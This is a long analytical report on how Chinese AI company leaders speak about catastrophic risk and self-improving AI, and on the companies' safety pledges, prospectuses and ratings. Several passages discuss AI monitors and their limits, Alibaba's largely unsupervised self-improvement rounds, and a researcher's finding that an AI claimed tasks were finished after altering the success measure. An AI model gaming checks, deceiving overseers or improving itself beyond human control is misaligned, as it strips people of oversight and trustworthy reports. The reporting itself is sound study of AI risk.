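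In the minutes, Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase. Models learned to reason step by step in 2025, and agents were the stage for 2026. The next was continual learning, which would let a model learn a job over a couple of months, as a new employee does. He thought such a model could replace workers everywhere and develop its own successor. People call that point the singularity, but he expected a gradual process that would speed up as AI helped with the research. Robots would come last, and AI would do much of the work of creating them.

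This order differs from StepFun's. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that Liang considered world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence, while Jiang and Yin thought the path to AGI went through the physical world. Both routes still include an AI that improves itself, and neither Liang nor Jiang is known to have discussed who would check the improvements.

Liang and Chen both seem to have expected machines to replace most workers. Chen saw this as a threat to society, while Liang used it to explain to investors how far the technology still had to go. Liang said DeepSeek's greatest risk was that its staff might leave. He worried that other people running DeepSeek's open models would get the details wrong, so that the models performed badly or cost too much, not that they would misuse them.

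ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour conversation. This is much stronger evidence than the lack of statements from Jiang, because the conversation was long, largely about AGI and not meant for publication. Liang wasn't watching his words for the public or the government, but he was asking for money, and the investors wanted to know about chips, revenue and timing. Their questions gave him several chances to discuss self-improving AI, but none of the investors asked whether it might be dangerous. The minutes therefore suggest that he wasn't thinking much about catastrophe, but they can't show how he would have answered a direct question about it.

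### 01.AI: Kai-Fu Lee on untested systems

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, talks about AI far more than Jiang or Liang. He used to run Google's business in China, chairs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and writes popular books. IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview connected with his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, describes him as hoping to avert "catastrophic disruption" to the global balance of power, national economies and people's souls. The word "catastrophic" is the interviewer's, and none of the three disruptions involves mass death or machines that people cannot stop.

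In March 2024, Lee was among the chief executives who heard the scientists of the Beijing dialogue present their red lines and discuss existential risk, including the argument about loss of control. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names him but does not record anything he said. His presence shows that he was willing to listen, and perhaps no more.

He was much blunter in October 2025, on a panel at the Digital Bridge conference. According to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025), he complained that the largest technology companies were racing to outpace one another and putting too little effort into making their models safe and "controllable". He warned that moving too fast without properly testing their systems could set off a large-scale crisis.

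This comes closer to a remark about catastrophe than anything from StepFun or DeepSeek. "Controllable" suggests loss of control, but a large-scale crisis could also be a cyberattack or a financial crash caused by software that followed its owner's instructions exactly, so the remark is best treated as borderline. Lee was also criticising other people's companies. 01.AI had by then given up training the largest models, so slower and more careful development would have affected it little.

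He spoke about safety again in February 2026, this time to a Chinese audience, on the New Year's programme where Wang Xiaochuan accepted AI as a species. Li's summary says AI safety requires an engineering approach, with explainable models and independent safety mechanisms. The summary mentions no specific danger, so the remark counts as general safety language.

An independent safety mechanism is a sensible idea. A lift has brakes that grip the rails if the car falls too fast, whatever has gone wrong with the motor. The equivalent for AI might be a separate program that monitors an agent and cuts off its access to other computers when it does something forbidden. But harmful behaviour by a very capable agent can be harder to detect than a falling lift, because it may look like useful work. If the monitoring program is a copy of the agent's model, it may also share the agent's faults. Still,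 Lee suggested a way of making AI safer, which neither Jiang nor Liang is known to have done. He also thought that young people should not fear AI.

By August 2026 Lee was again talking mostly about work. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he predicted that AI would outperform people in every field that involves data, leaving them to specialise in intuition, emotional connection and dealing with one another. He was discussing human value and jobs, but the prediction also matters for his safety mechanisms. Monitoring an AI system is largely data work, so if he is right, people will have to leave much of it to other AI systems.

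## The incumbents: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei

The five incumbents make most of their money from businesses such as advertising, shopping, games and telecoms equipment. If wanting to build AGI affects how readily leaders talk about catastrophe, the heads of these companies should talk about it differently from the startup founders. Alibaba is the most useful of the five for testing this because it adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025 while remaining as large and established as before.

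### Baidu: the danger of standing still

On 4 May 2023, three days after the news that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, talked to his staff about Hinton. He brought him up because some bloggers were blaming Baidu for losing a bidding contest a decade earlier for Hinton and two of his students, one of whom, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI. According to 腾讯's *李彦宏内部讲话:也许很快赶上ChatGPT 也许永远赶不上* (2023), Li replied that Google had paid over $40 million more than Baidu offered and had not made ChatGPT either. He argued that computing power could not guarantee Baidu a lead in AGI, because a company can buy computers but not the ability to innovate.

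Two weeks later, Li spoke at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin about whether large models would put people out of work. He thought they would create more jobs than they destroyed, as earlier industrial revolutions had. Pandaily's *Baidu’s Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* quotes him as calling the unpredictable risks of carrying on out of inertia, without inventing anything, "the biggest threat to humanity", greater than the uncertainty that innovation brings.

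Li could be right about AI, but only if delay would add little safety, and he offered no argument that this is so. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better medicine might cure. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But if a year of extra safety work lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. Both assumptions are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result. Li also compared innovation with a complete halt to it, which hardly anybody had proposed. The open letter published in March called for a pause of at least six months, and only for models more powerful than GPT-4.

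Li was responding to worries about unemployment, and he named stagnation as the threat. He mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control in his reported remarks, so they count as general safety language, although they come close to dismissing catastrophe.

In June he sounded more cautious. At a government-backed forum in Qufu, he called for laws and ethical standards and for developers to put risk prevention first, according to Ma (2023), in *Building secure, trusted AI*. He also wanted room to experiment and correct mistakes. The two speeches are compatible, since he expected good rules to help innovation. In April the Politburo had asked, in a single sentence, for attention to AGI, an innovation ecosystem and risk prevention, and Robin Li made much the same points. His idea of safety included the text a chatbot produces. The TMTPost reporter Li (2023) noted that Robin Li presented Baidu's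 new model, Ernie 3.5, as a security upgrade as well as a technical one, with improvements in "content safety".

By 2024 Robin Li had a simpler reason not to dwell on catastrophic risk. At the VivaTech conference in Paris that May, he said AGI was more than ten years away and that he feared AI was not improving fast enough. If that forecast is right, he can reasonably leave the problem of controlling AGI for later. But the forecast is also convenient for Baidu, whose main interest is in applications. In July he said at WAIC that a foundation model without applications was worth nothing.

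His message in 2025 was much the same. In Dubai that February, he discussed the falling cost of running AI and concluded that "you just cannot stop investing" (Fortune, 2025). In November, Baidu launched Famou, an agent it described as self-evolving. Famou looks for better solutions to industrial problems by generating variants and keeping the ones that work. It improves these solutions, not the underlying model, so it falls far short of the self-improvement that Yang Zhilin wanted.

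### How Alibaba arrived at superintelligence

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), a co-founder of Alibaba, became its chief executive in September 2023 and set two priorities for the company, "user first" and "AI-driven". A year later, at Alibaba's annual Apsara conference in Hangzhou, he said that generative AI would achieve most by taking over the digital world and changing the physical one, rather than through a new phone app. He meant that AI would come to run most software and, through robots and cars, much else, and did not intend "taking over" as a warning. He thought the industry was still at an early stage of the change to AGI.

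In February 2025 Wu called AGI the company's "primary objective", according to Ding (2025), in *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*. That September, again at Apsara, he said that AGI now appeared inevitable and was only a beginning. Alibaba would aim for artificial superintelligence, which he defined as intelligence that surpasses human cognition and can improve itself. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Afra also found it out of character, because Wu rarely speaks in public and the heads of large Chinese companies had avoided grand predictions for years.

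### Wu's three stages

Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* includes an English transcript of the 2025 speech, so readers can check what Wu said about control at each stage.

Wu called the first stage "learning from humans". The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form, and models trained on it learned to hold conversations and to reason in several steps. He said this stage was largely over, and that AI had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD in three years.

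In the second stage, "assisting humans", AI acts in the world. It breaks large tasks into parts, uses software and devices as tools, and makes new tools when it needs them. Wu placed the industry at this stage in 2025. He considered programming the critical skill because an agent that writes its own code can in theory handle problems of any complexity. He said agents and robots might one day outnumber people.

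The third stage, "surpassing humans", has two requirements. The first is raw data. Wu said that AI mostly learns about the physical world second-hand, from what people have written. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's model from customer surveys and meetings. He thought an AI with access to all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better one. The second requirement is self-learning. Models would build the infrastructure for their own training, improve the flow of data and upgrade their own architecture. They would also keep learning while people used them, so that "every interaction will act as fine-tuning".

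People have a clear role in the second stage, where AI works towards "human-defined goals". Wu did not mention who sets the goals or approves an upgrade in the third stage, where the models themselves would "correct biases". The omission may reflect how little a keynote can cover, and it would be unfair to treat it as a policy, but it concerns the stage where control becomes difficult.

Continual learning would also disrupt safety testing. Developers normally test a finished model and then release it, assuming customers will use the same model. If every conversation changes the model, test results may be out of date within days. Developers could test continuously or freeze the model between upgrades, but Wu discussed neither.

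Raw data is less of a worry. People can crash-test a car designed by an AI without understanding why the AI chose that shape. An AI designing its own successor is a bigger problem, because nobody has an equally reliable test for the successor.

Near the end of the speech, Wu asked "how will we coexist?" with intelligence beyond human capacity. He answered that "we are optimistic about the future", and gave the example of a programmer who types one instruction in the evening and finds a working system the next morning. He suggested that everyone might one day have the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI, working for them around the clock. The programmer example assumes that a superintelligence would still take instructions, which people who fear loss of control doubt. No interviewer had steered Wu to the subject, and he mentioned neither disaster nor loss of control, so the speech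 counts as an unprompted AGI forecast.

Wu was just as relaxed about concentrated ownership, which had concerned Yan Junjie of MiniMax two months earlier. He expected the world to end up with only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms, and he wanted Alibaba to run one. But he promised to keep Alibaba's Qwen models open so that they could become the Android of the AI era.

Wu's forecast also helped promote Alibaba's business. The company rents out computers, and a world full of agents working day and night would need a great many of them, whoever built the best model. In the same speech he confirmed a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years. ChinaTalk, which republished Afra's essay, wrote that Wu seemed sincere but that a rise in Alibaba's share price probably explained more of the change in tone. Afra thought much of the speech echoed Silicon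 Valley. If Wu was borrowing from there, he did so selectively, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made similar promises of cures and abundance but had also signed a warning about extinction.

Wu soon changed his terms. At Wuzhen that November, he named the three stages intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence, and said the industry was entering the second. By this account, AGI had become a "present reality", as Zhang (2025) put it in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. Six weeks earlier, Wu had spoken of AGI as something still to be achieved.

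### Thirty-three rounds without people

By September 2026 Alibaba had begun what Wu had described as the third stage. At that year's Apsara conference, Wu said that machines do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as people do, and would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. That implies growth of at least 33,000 times (1,000 ÷ 0.03), after which people would do about 0.1 per cent of the world's thinking. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) reported his view that the technical route to superintelligence was becoming clearer. Alibaba planned to train models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and to have data centres totalling over 20 gigawatts by 2032.

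Wu compared AI that writes code to the electric light. Edison's first power station mostly replaced oil lamps, and electric washing machines came later. He thought the typical products of the machine-intelligence age did not exist yet.

Alibaba planned to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. Liu Dayiheng, who leads the work on Qwen's language models, described how the company had tried this on Qwen3.8-Max, according to 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026). The model analyzed internal test logs and user feedback to find its own weaknesses. It then built a process for generating training data, designed experiments and diagnosed what had gone wrong. Data that helped a smaller model was used to train the large one. The work ran for more than a month and completed 33 effective rounds. With other training methods added, the model's score on an index from the testing company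 Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45, though it is unclear how much of the gain came from self-improvement.

Liu gave two more examples. The model adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model for a new Alibaba chip it had not encountered before, and raised the output by 96 per cent. It also worked for over 60 hours on the design of a chip component, calling design tools more than 10,000 times, and reduced the component's area by 42 per cent. So Alibaba's model was helping to improve its own training, the software that runs such models and the chips they run on.

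李 (2026) wrote in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that people had "zero participation" (零参与) in the 33 rounds. That is probably not quite literally true, since somebody started the process and somebody presumably decided to release the result. If it were, the process would cross the first of the Beijing red lines, on self-improvement. Alibaba was nonetheless reporting something it had done, whereas Tang Jie's "fully self-training" was a plan when he announced it. Neither account of the conference mentions who could have stopped the process, or when.

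OpenAI published a warning about the same technique that day. It said that fully autonomous self-improvement did not exist yet and that nobody should pursue it unless they could do so safely, because people might lose effective control of AI development. 张静 (2026) asked Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, about it in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*. In his research on self-improvement, Ma had found that an AI sometimes reported a task as finished when it had instead changed the measure of success. He considered talk of AI doomsday exaggerated but wanted developers to build safety into a model's training from the start.

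Ma's finding matters for a process in which the model designs its own experiments and diagnoses its own errors. A score from an outside company is a useful check because Qwen could not change it. But the score measures ability, and would probably not show whether 33 rounds had made the model more resistant to correction.

Control did come up at the conference, as a feature for business customers. Li Feifei, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud division, listed four things that companies need from AI agents. One was autonomous operation and continuous evolution, and another combined security, control, trust and identity checks. In practice this means deciding which files an agent may open and keeping a record of what it does. These measures offer some protection, because an agent without the password to a system has a harder time doing damage there. But they were meant for customers'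 agents, and nothing in the reports suggests that Alibaba applied them to Qwen's work on itself.

Wu reportedly said that AI should align with human "culture, aesthetics and values" (对齐人类的文化、审美和价值观). He was discussing models that understand voices and facial expressions, so he seems to have meant AI that people find easy to deal with. Press reports cover only parts of the 2026 speech and may have omitted other remarks about risk, so the 2025 transcript is better evidence of what Wu left out.

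### What the change of aim did to Wu's language

Wu ran Alibaba in both 2024 and 2025, and the company stayed about the same size, but his predictions changed a great deal. In 2024 he was talking about AI running the world's software, and by late 2025 about AI that redesigns itself and outgrows people. If ambition alone led company heads to discuss catastrophe, his speech on superintelligence should have shown some sign of it, but the only one was the question about coexistence. The new aim didn't make him more guarded either, since he described self-improvement in more detail than before.

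Alibaba's chief executive said no more about catastrophe than the startups' founders did, even though his company was established and well funded. This counts against the idea that the founders said little only because their companies were young and short of money. But he is just one executive at one company, and he had investors to persuade throughout.

### Jack Ma, Joe Tsai and a Qwen researcher

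Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, had been blunter years earlier. In August 2019 he debated Elon Musk at WAIC, and when Musk raised the danger of AI, Ma said he did not think it was a threat. He argued that machines would never control people because people had invented them. Ma was denying a catastrophic risk, and his argument is weak because inventors fairly often lose control of their inventions, as has happened with computer viruses.

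In April 2025, Ma, who no longer held an executive post, told Alibaba's staff that AI should serve people and not replace them. According to Ding, Ma wanted machines to understand people, "to think like us and do things we can't", and he thought technologists had a duty to make sure AI supports humankind. This is general safety language, and nobody had asked him about risk. His remarks are slightly at odds with the speech Wu gave five months later. Both men expected AI to do things people cannot, but Ma at least saw its support for humankind as something technologists had to bring about.

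Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told an investment conference in Hong Kong in March 2025 that he thought he could see the beginnings of a bubble in data centre construction. He was warning of a risk to investors, so the remark falls outside the scheme.

Alibaba's most direct remark came from a researcher, Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, at the AGI-Next discussion in January 2026, where Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin also spoke. Talking about AI that takes the initiative, he said he worried less about a model saying something it shouldn't than about it doing something it shouldn't, such as getting the idea to throw a bomb into the conference hall. He compared the remedy to raising a child in the right direction. His example falls short of mass death, so this is a borderline case of general safety language. But Lin was describing an AI that acts on a harmful idea of its own, and Wu's reported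 speeches contain nothing like it.

### Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei

This account of what the heads of these three companies said relies on a few well-known remarks, not a systematic search. The remarks show some of what each was willing to say, but gaps between them are not evidence that anyone stayed silent.

Pony Ma, the founder and chief executive of Tencent, proposed at WAIC in 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The company's policy arm, the Tencent Research Institute, turned the four words into an ethical framework and promoted it in English as ARCC. This is general safety language, since "controllable" could cover loss of control in the full sense but could equally describe a self-driving car with a brake pedal. In May 2023 Ma told shareholders that AI was an opportunity that comes once in several hundred years, and that over such a long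 period it hardly matters who brings out the light bulb a month earlier. He was explaining why Tencent had not rushed out a chatbot, though someone worried about unsafe AI might have used the same argument for taking more time over testing.

The clearest statement about catastrophic risk from any incumbent after 2023 came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and again from a researcher. Li Hang, its head of research, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024 alongside Zhipu's Zhang Peng. His signature has the same limits as Zhang's and, unlike Zhang, he did not run his company. In his best-known remark on AGI, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, had told staff that January that the company had been slow to notice large models. Like Alibaba, ByteDance became more ambitious about AGI, and a year later it set up a team called Seed Edge for long-term research on it.

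Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, was asked about the dangers of AI when he shared a stage with Yuval Noah Harari at Davos in January 2020. He replied that people had always feared new technology and that AI was not as harmful as the atomic bomb. This counts as a prompted catastrophe remark because he was denying that AI could do damage on that scale. In June 2025 he told People's Daily that AI might be humanity's last technological revolution, apart perhaps from nuclear fusion. He added that its development would take decades or even centuries, so China need not worry about being behind. His remark about a last revolution resembles one from 1965 by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

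He explained Huawei's priorities to a group of student programmers that November, saying that American companies were exploring AGI and superintelligence while China concentrated on applying AI in industry. But Huawei's forecast from the same year, *Intelligent World 2035*, called AGI the most transformative technology of the coming decade.

All five companies now sell AI that acts by itself or supply the chips for it. Tencent and ByteDance each had an office agent on the market by August 2026, when Alibaba opened a rival to the public, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). In September, the American commentator Michael Parekh (2026) concluded in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* that Chinese AI leaders were not writing long essays on AI risk like those of Sam Altman and other American AI leaders. His conclusion fits the incumbents well. Parekh also found that his four Chinese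 examples gave no timelines, but this is not true of Chinese leaders in general, since Tang Jie and Wang Xiaochuan had both given dates.

| Speaker | Company | Date | Kind of remark | Prompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li | Baidu | May 2023 | General safety language, close to a denial of catastrophe | Unprompted |
| Robin Li | Baidu | June 2023 | General safety language | Unprompted |
| Robin Li | Baidu | May 2024 | AGI forecast | Unclear |
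| Eddie Wu | Alibaba | September 2024 | AGI forecast | Unprompted |
| Eddie Wu | Alibaba | September 2025 | AGI forecast | Unprompted |
| Eddie Wu | Alibaba | September 2026 | AGI forecast | Unprompted |
| Jack Ma | Alibaba | August 2019 | Catastrophe remark (denial) | Prompted, by Musk |
| Jack Ma | Alibaba | April 2025 | General safety language | Unprompted |
| Lin Junyang, researcher | Alibaba | January 2026 | General safety language (borderline) | Unprompted |
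| Pony Ma | Tencent | September 2018 | General safety language | Unprompted |
| Li Hang, head of research | ByteDance | March 2024 | Catastrophe remark (signature) | Unprompted |
| Ren Zhengfei | Huawei | January 2020 | Catastrophe remark (denial) | Prompted |
| Ren Zhengfei | Huawei | June 2025 | AGI forecast, loosely | Unclear |

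## What the companies put in writing

Signed pledges and stock-market filings are easier to judge than a founder's evasive answer in an interview, because outsiders can compare them with what the company does next. Zhipu and MiniMax have the most documents of this kind. Both signed two sets of safety pledges, and both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

### The Seoul Commitments

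On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, known as the Seoul Commitments, which sixteen companies had agreed to. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, and its chief executive gave the summit a statement about AGI and human values. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reported that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, so at least some of the companies that didn't sign knew about the commitments.

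Companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model becomes intolerable, and to measure how close their models come to those thresholds. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

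Suppose a company sets its hacking threshold at one unaided break-in per ten attempts on a well-defended network, and a new model manages three. The company has to add safeguards, perhaps by training the model to refuse, and test again. It can release the model if the model now refuses every time, but it has promised to withhold it if testers can still get three break-ins by rewording the request.

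The promise has two weak points. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can set them at levels its models will never reach. The commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Yan Junjie has said that Chinese models are slightly behind the best American ones, so MiniMax could argue that its models fall just short of that standard. But if the commitments don't cover MiniMax's models, it is hard to see why the company signed them.

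The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. MLex (2025) reported that day that the new names included Chinese companies such as MiniMax. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, also joined.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Chinese companies were by then ten months past the deadline. The only other signatories without a framework were Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi.

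In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, surveyed several developers about their work. Zhipu described the status of its framework by choosing the answer "Published & Implementation in progress". In November the institute (2025) recorded the framework in almost exactly those words, so it probably relied on the company's answer. METR found no such document a few weeks later. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026 with evidence up to 3 June, also concluded that Zhipu had no published framework.

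Zhipu may have meant an internal policy or documents it had given to Chinese regulators. Neither would meet the promise to publish a framework, because publishing is meant to let outsiders read it. METR's is the latest known check on MiniMax and 01.AI, and either company could have published a framework in 2026.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. All five incumbents signed, ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Of the five startups, Zhipu and MiniMax signed. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan did not sign at first, but they may have joined later. DeepSeek and 01.AI also signed, though AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists them under the literal translations "DeepQuest" and "Zero One Everything".

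Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. The two differ most on what a company must do when it finds a serious danger.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Assess them before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Manage risk throughout development and deployment, with no separate category for severe risks |
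| Thresholds | Define when a risk becomes intolerable, give examples and monitor how close each model is | Set "realistic safety risk baselines", with no stated consequence for crossing one |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold | No equivalent |
| Testing | Have people inside and outside the company attack the model to find severe and new threats | Have experts attack the model before release; check reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
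| Loss of control | Not named | Study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots |
| Open models | Not named | Take appropriate safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased models from theft | Guard against poisoned training data, encrypt business data and test systems for weaknesses |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety measures and tell the public about risks, with no deadline |

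The largest difference is that the Chinese commitments have no stopping clause. A company could test a model, find that it helps people make biological weapons, try and fail to reduce the danger, disclose it, and release the model anyway. That would break the Seoul Commitments but arguably not the Chinese ones. But the Chinese companies did promise to study uncontrollable behaviour, which the Seoul text does not mention by name, and to take care with open models, where Chinese developers are strongest.

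Singer suggested that the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and may have considered red lines too restrictive, especially after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. This is plausible and fits the April 2023 Politburo sentence that put innovation and risk prevention side by side. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhipu and MiniMax accepted a stopping clause from foreign governments and seem to have suffered no harm as a result.

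A revised text followed on 26 July 2025, at a WAIC session that Geoffrey Hinton attended. Hinton warned in Shanghai the same day that AI might take over. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) prints the revised text in both languages. It adds a commitment to international cooperation and a promise to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in high-risk situations. It drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the Chinese text's only explicit reference to control, and still has no stopping clause. The deletion may have been simple tidying, since the same sentence had also covered bias and discrimination. But the new wording concerns what people might do with AI, so it does not cover a system that escapes control without being misused.

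### The prospectuses

Investors who lose money may sue a company that left a serious risk out of its prospectus. Lawyers therefore list nearly everything that could go wrong, so a listed risk is weak evidence that anyone at the company worries about it. A warning is stronger evidence if it names a product, an event or a sum of money, or if a rival's prospectus has no similar warning.

The AI risk factor in Zhipu's prospectus contains nothing about AGI or loss of control, although Zhang Peng had signed a statement about existential risk less than two years earlier. In the English version that saranormous posted online, the company says AI presents "risks and challenges, such as potential misuse by third parties for inappropriate purposes". MiniMax used the same words in a draft of its own prospectus, which suggests that the two companies' lawyers drew on the same stock phrases. Zhipu also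 mentions bias, privacy lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

Zhipu planned to spend about 70 per cent of the net proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, on research into general-purpose models, and to split the rest equally among its model platform, partnerships and investments, and general expenses. The Beijing statement that Zhang signed had called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would be nearly HK$1 billion of that research money. Zhipu's plan had no separate allocation for safety, though the company may have intended to spend some of the research money on it.

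MiniMax told investors that it was working towards AI that could do the full range of human intellectual tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The draft also contains a much more specific warning than Zhipu's. MiniMax said that as models grow more complex, they might "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests" or develop unanticipated abilities such as "strategic planning or deception", and that competitive pressure could make these risks worse.

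This is most of the argument for fearing loss of control, and it uses "misaligned" in the sense Yan had avoided in his speeches. It also fits poorly with his Shanghai speech, about five months before the listing, in which he presented competition between many developers as protection against monopoly. But the draft barely counts as general safety language, because the harm it ultimately describes is to MiniMax: a worse reputation, closer attention from regulators and less trust from users. It does not say that people might be unable to stop such a system.

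The statement is also the company's, and a lawyer probably wrote it, so crediting Yan with the idea would be a mistake. But directors take responsibility for a prospectus, so he almost certainly knew the subject existed.

MiniMax was much more specific about harm already affecting its industry. It mentioned lawsuits alleging that other companies' chatbots had contributed to suicide, and the risk of minors becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In December 2024, Apple had removed an earlier version of MiniMax's companion app, Talkie, from its store in some places for about two months. MiniMax said that Apple gave no reason and that, to the best of its knowledge, the app was neither faulty nor illegal. MiniMax changed some of the app's features before Apple restored it.

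Disney and other American studios were suing MiniMax for copyright infringement over videos of their characters, and the company calculated a worst case of $75 million, based on up to $150,000 for each of about 500 registered works. By contrast, the passage on deception names no MiniMax model, test or incident. Nobody could estimate that risk in dollars, but MiniMax could have described what it had seen in training, as its researcher Olive Song did on a podcast a few weeks later.

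MiniMax warned investors that rivals might use its open models to compete with it and that it might be sued over software licences. The risk factor on open source does not mention that criminals might misuse a downloaded model.

Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) dates MiniMax's final prospectus to 31 December 2025. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan had not listed by early December 2026. Zhipu has since reported its 2025 results under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas, and explained AGI to shareholders with a formula in which "AGI Commercial Value" equals the upper bound of intelligence multiplied by the amount of text its models process. This is a theory of revenue, and it would apply equally to a safe AGI and a dangerous one until the dangerous one caused harm.

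### What Zhipu says it tests

The 2025 survey contains the most detailed account of Zhipu's safety work. One question was about task-specific fine-tuning, in which developers train a copy of a model to be good at something dangerous. This shows what a malicious user might do with the model after similar training, so it is especially useful for models that anyone can download. Zhipu said it had run such tests on biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and politics. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI said they had run none. OpenAI said it instead tested models without their usual refusals, which it thought was enough because it was not releasing those models for download.

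According to this answer, Zhipu was running a demanding test that a richer rival had skipped. Zhipu reported testing for how people might misuse its models, but it did not choose the survey's option "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy". That category is the closest to loss of control because it covers models that hide their aims or act on their own. The fifth Beijing red line, on systems that mislead their designers, also covers deception.

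Zhipu also said it had a written policy of telling a regulator if tests showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company never released the model. OpenAI and xAI had no such policy. Zhipu's policy could be a valuable safeguard, but outsiders cannot tell when the company would have to notify the regulator unless it publishes a framework that defines unacceptable risk. Zhipu reported that it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, though that would not affect downloaded copies.

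The survey then asked whether the company had a plan to keep AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. Zhipu said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached AGI. That is a poor reason, since other researchers need to find any flaws in the plan before AGI exists. Zhipu's answer resembles Yang Zhilin's that it was too early to think about protecting humanity, although Zhipu claimed to have already thought about it. Zhipu also declined to describe its safety teams, calling the matter confidential.

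A year later, the seven experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index gave Zhipu an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. They gave it a C− for current harms, above Meta's D−. The F is hard to reconcile with the survey unless the experts gave little credit for tests that outsiders couldn't inspect. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure, and a list of subjects without results gives graders very little evidence.

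The Index also describes relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". It gives the same recommendations, word for word, to Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the phrase does not single out Zhipu. Elsewhere it calls Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. Alibaba also received an F for risk assessment, but the Index praises it for disclosing more than its peers about how readily its models act against their instructions or purpose. This is closer to a test for loss of control than anything Zhipu reported. The Index covers nine companies, but not MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun or Baichuan.

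### The use of an unkept promise

The Seoul Commitments were arguably worthless. Zhipu got credit for signing in May 2024 but had still not published a framework two years later. Investors do not seem to have minded. When Zhipu sold shares in January 2026, eleven months after the deadline for publishing one, Hong Kong investors asked for more than 1,100 times as many as they were offered, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which did publish frameworks, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. A pledge that companies can break without penalty may even do harm if it persuades a government that legislation is unnecessary.

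People can call Zhipu late only because it promised something by a date. METR could list Zhipu and MiniMax as companies that owed the public a document, but not Moonshot, which had promised nothing. Published frameworks also let outsiders examine what a company has committed to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria. They noted that new laws increasingly build such documents into their reporting requirements, so a company can end up having to answer for a framework it adopted voluntarily.

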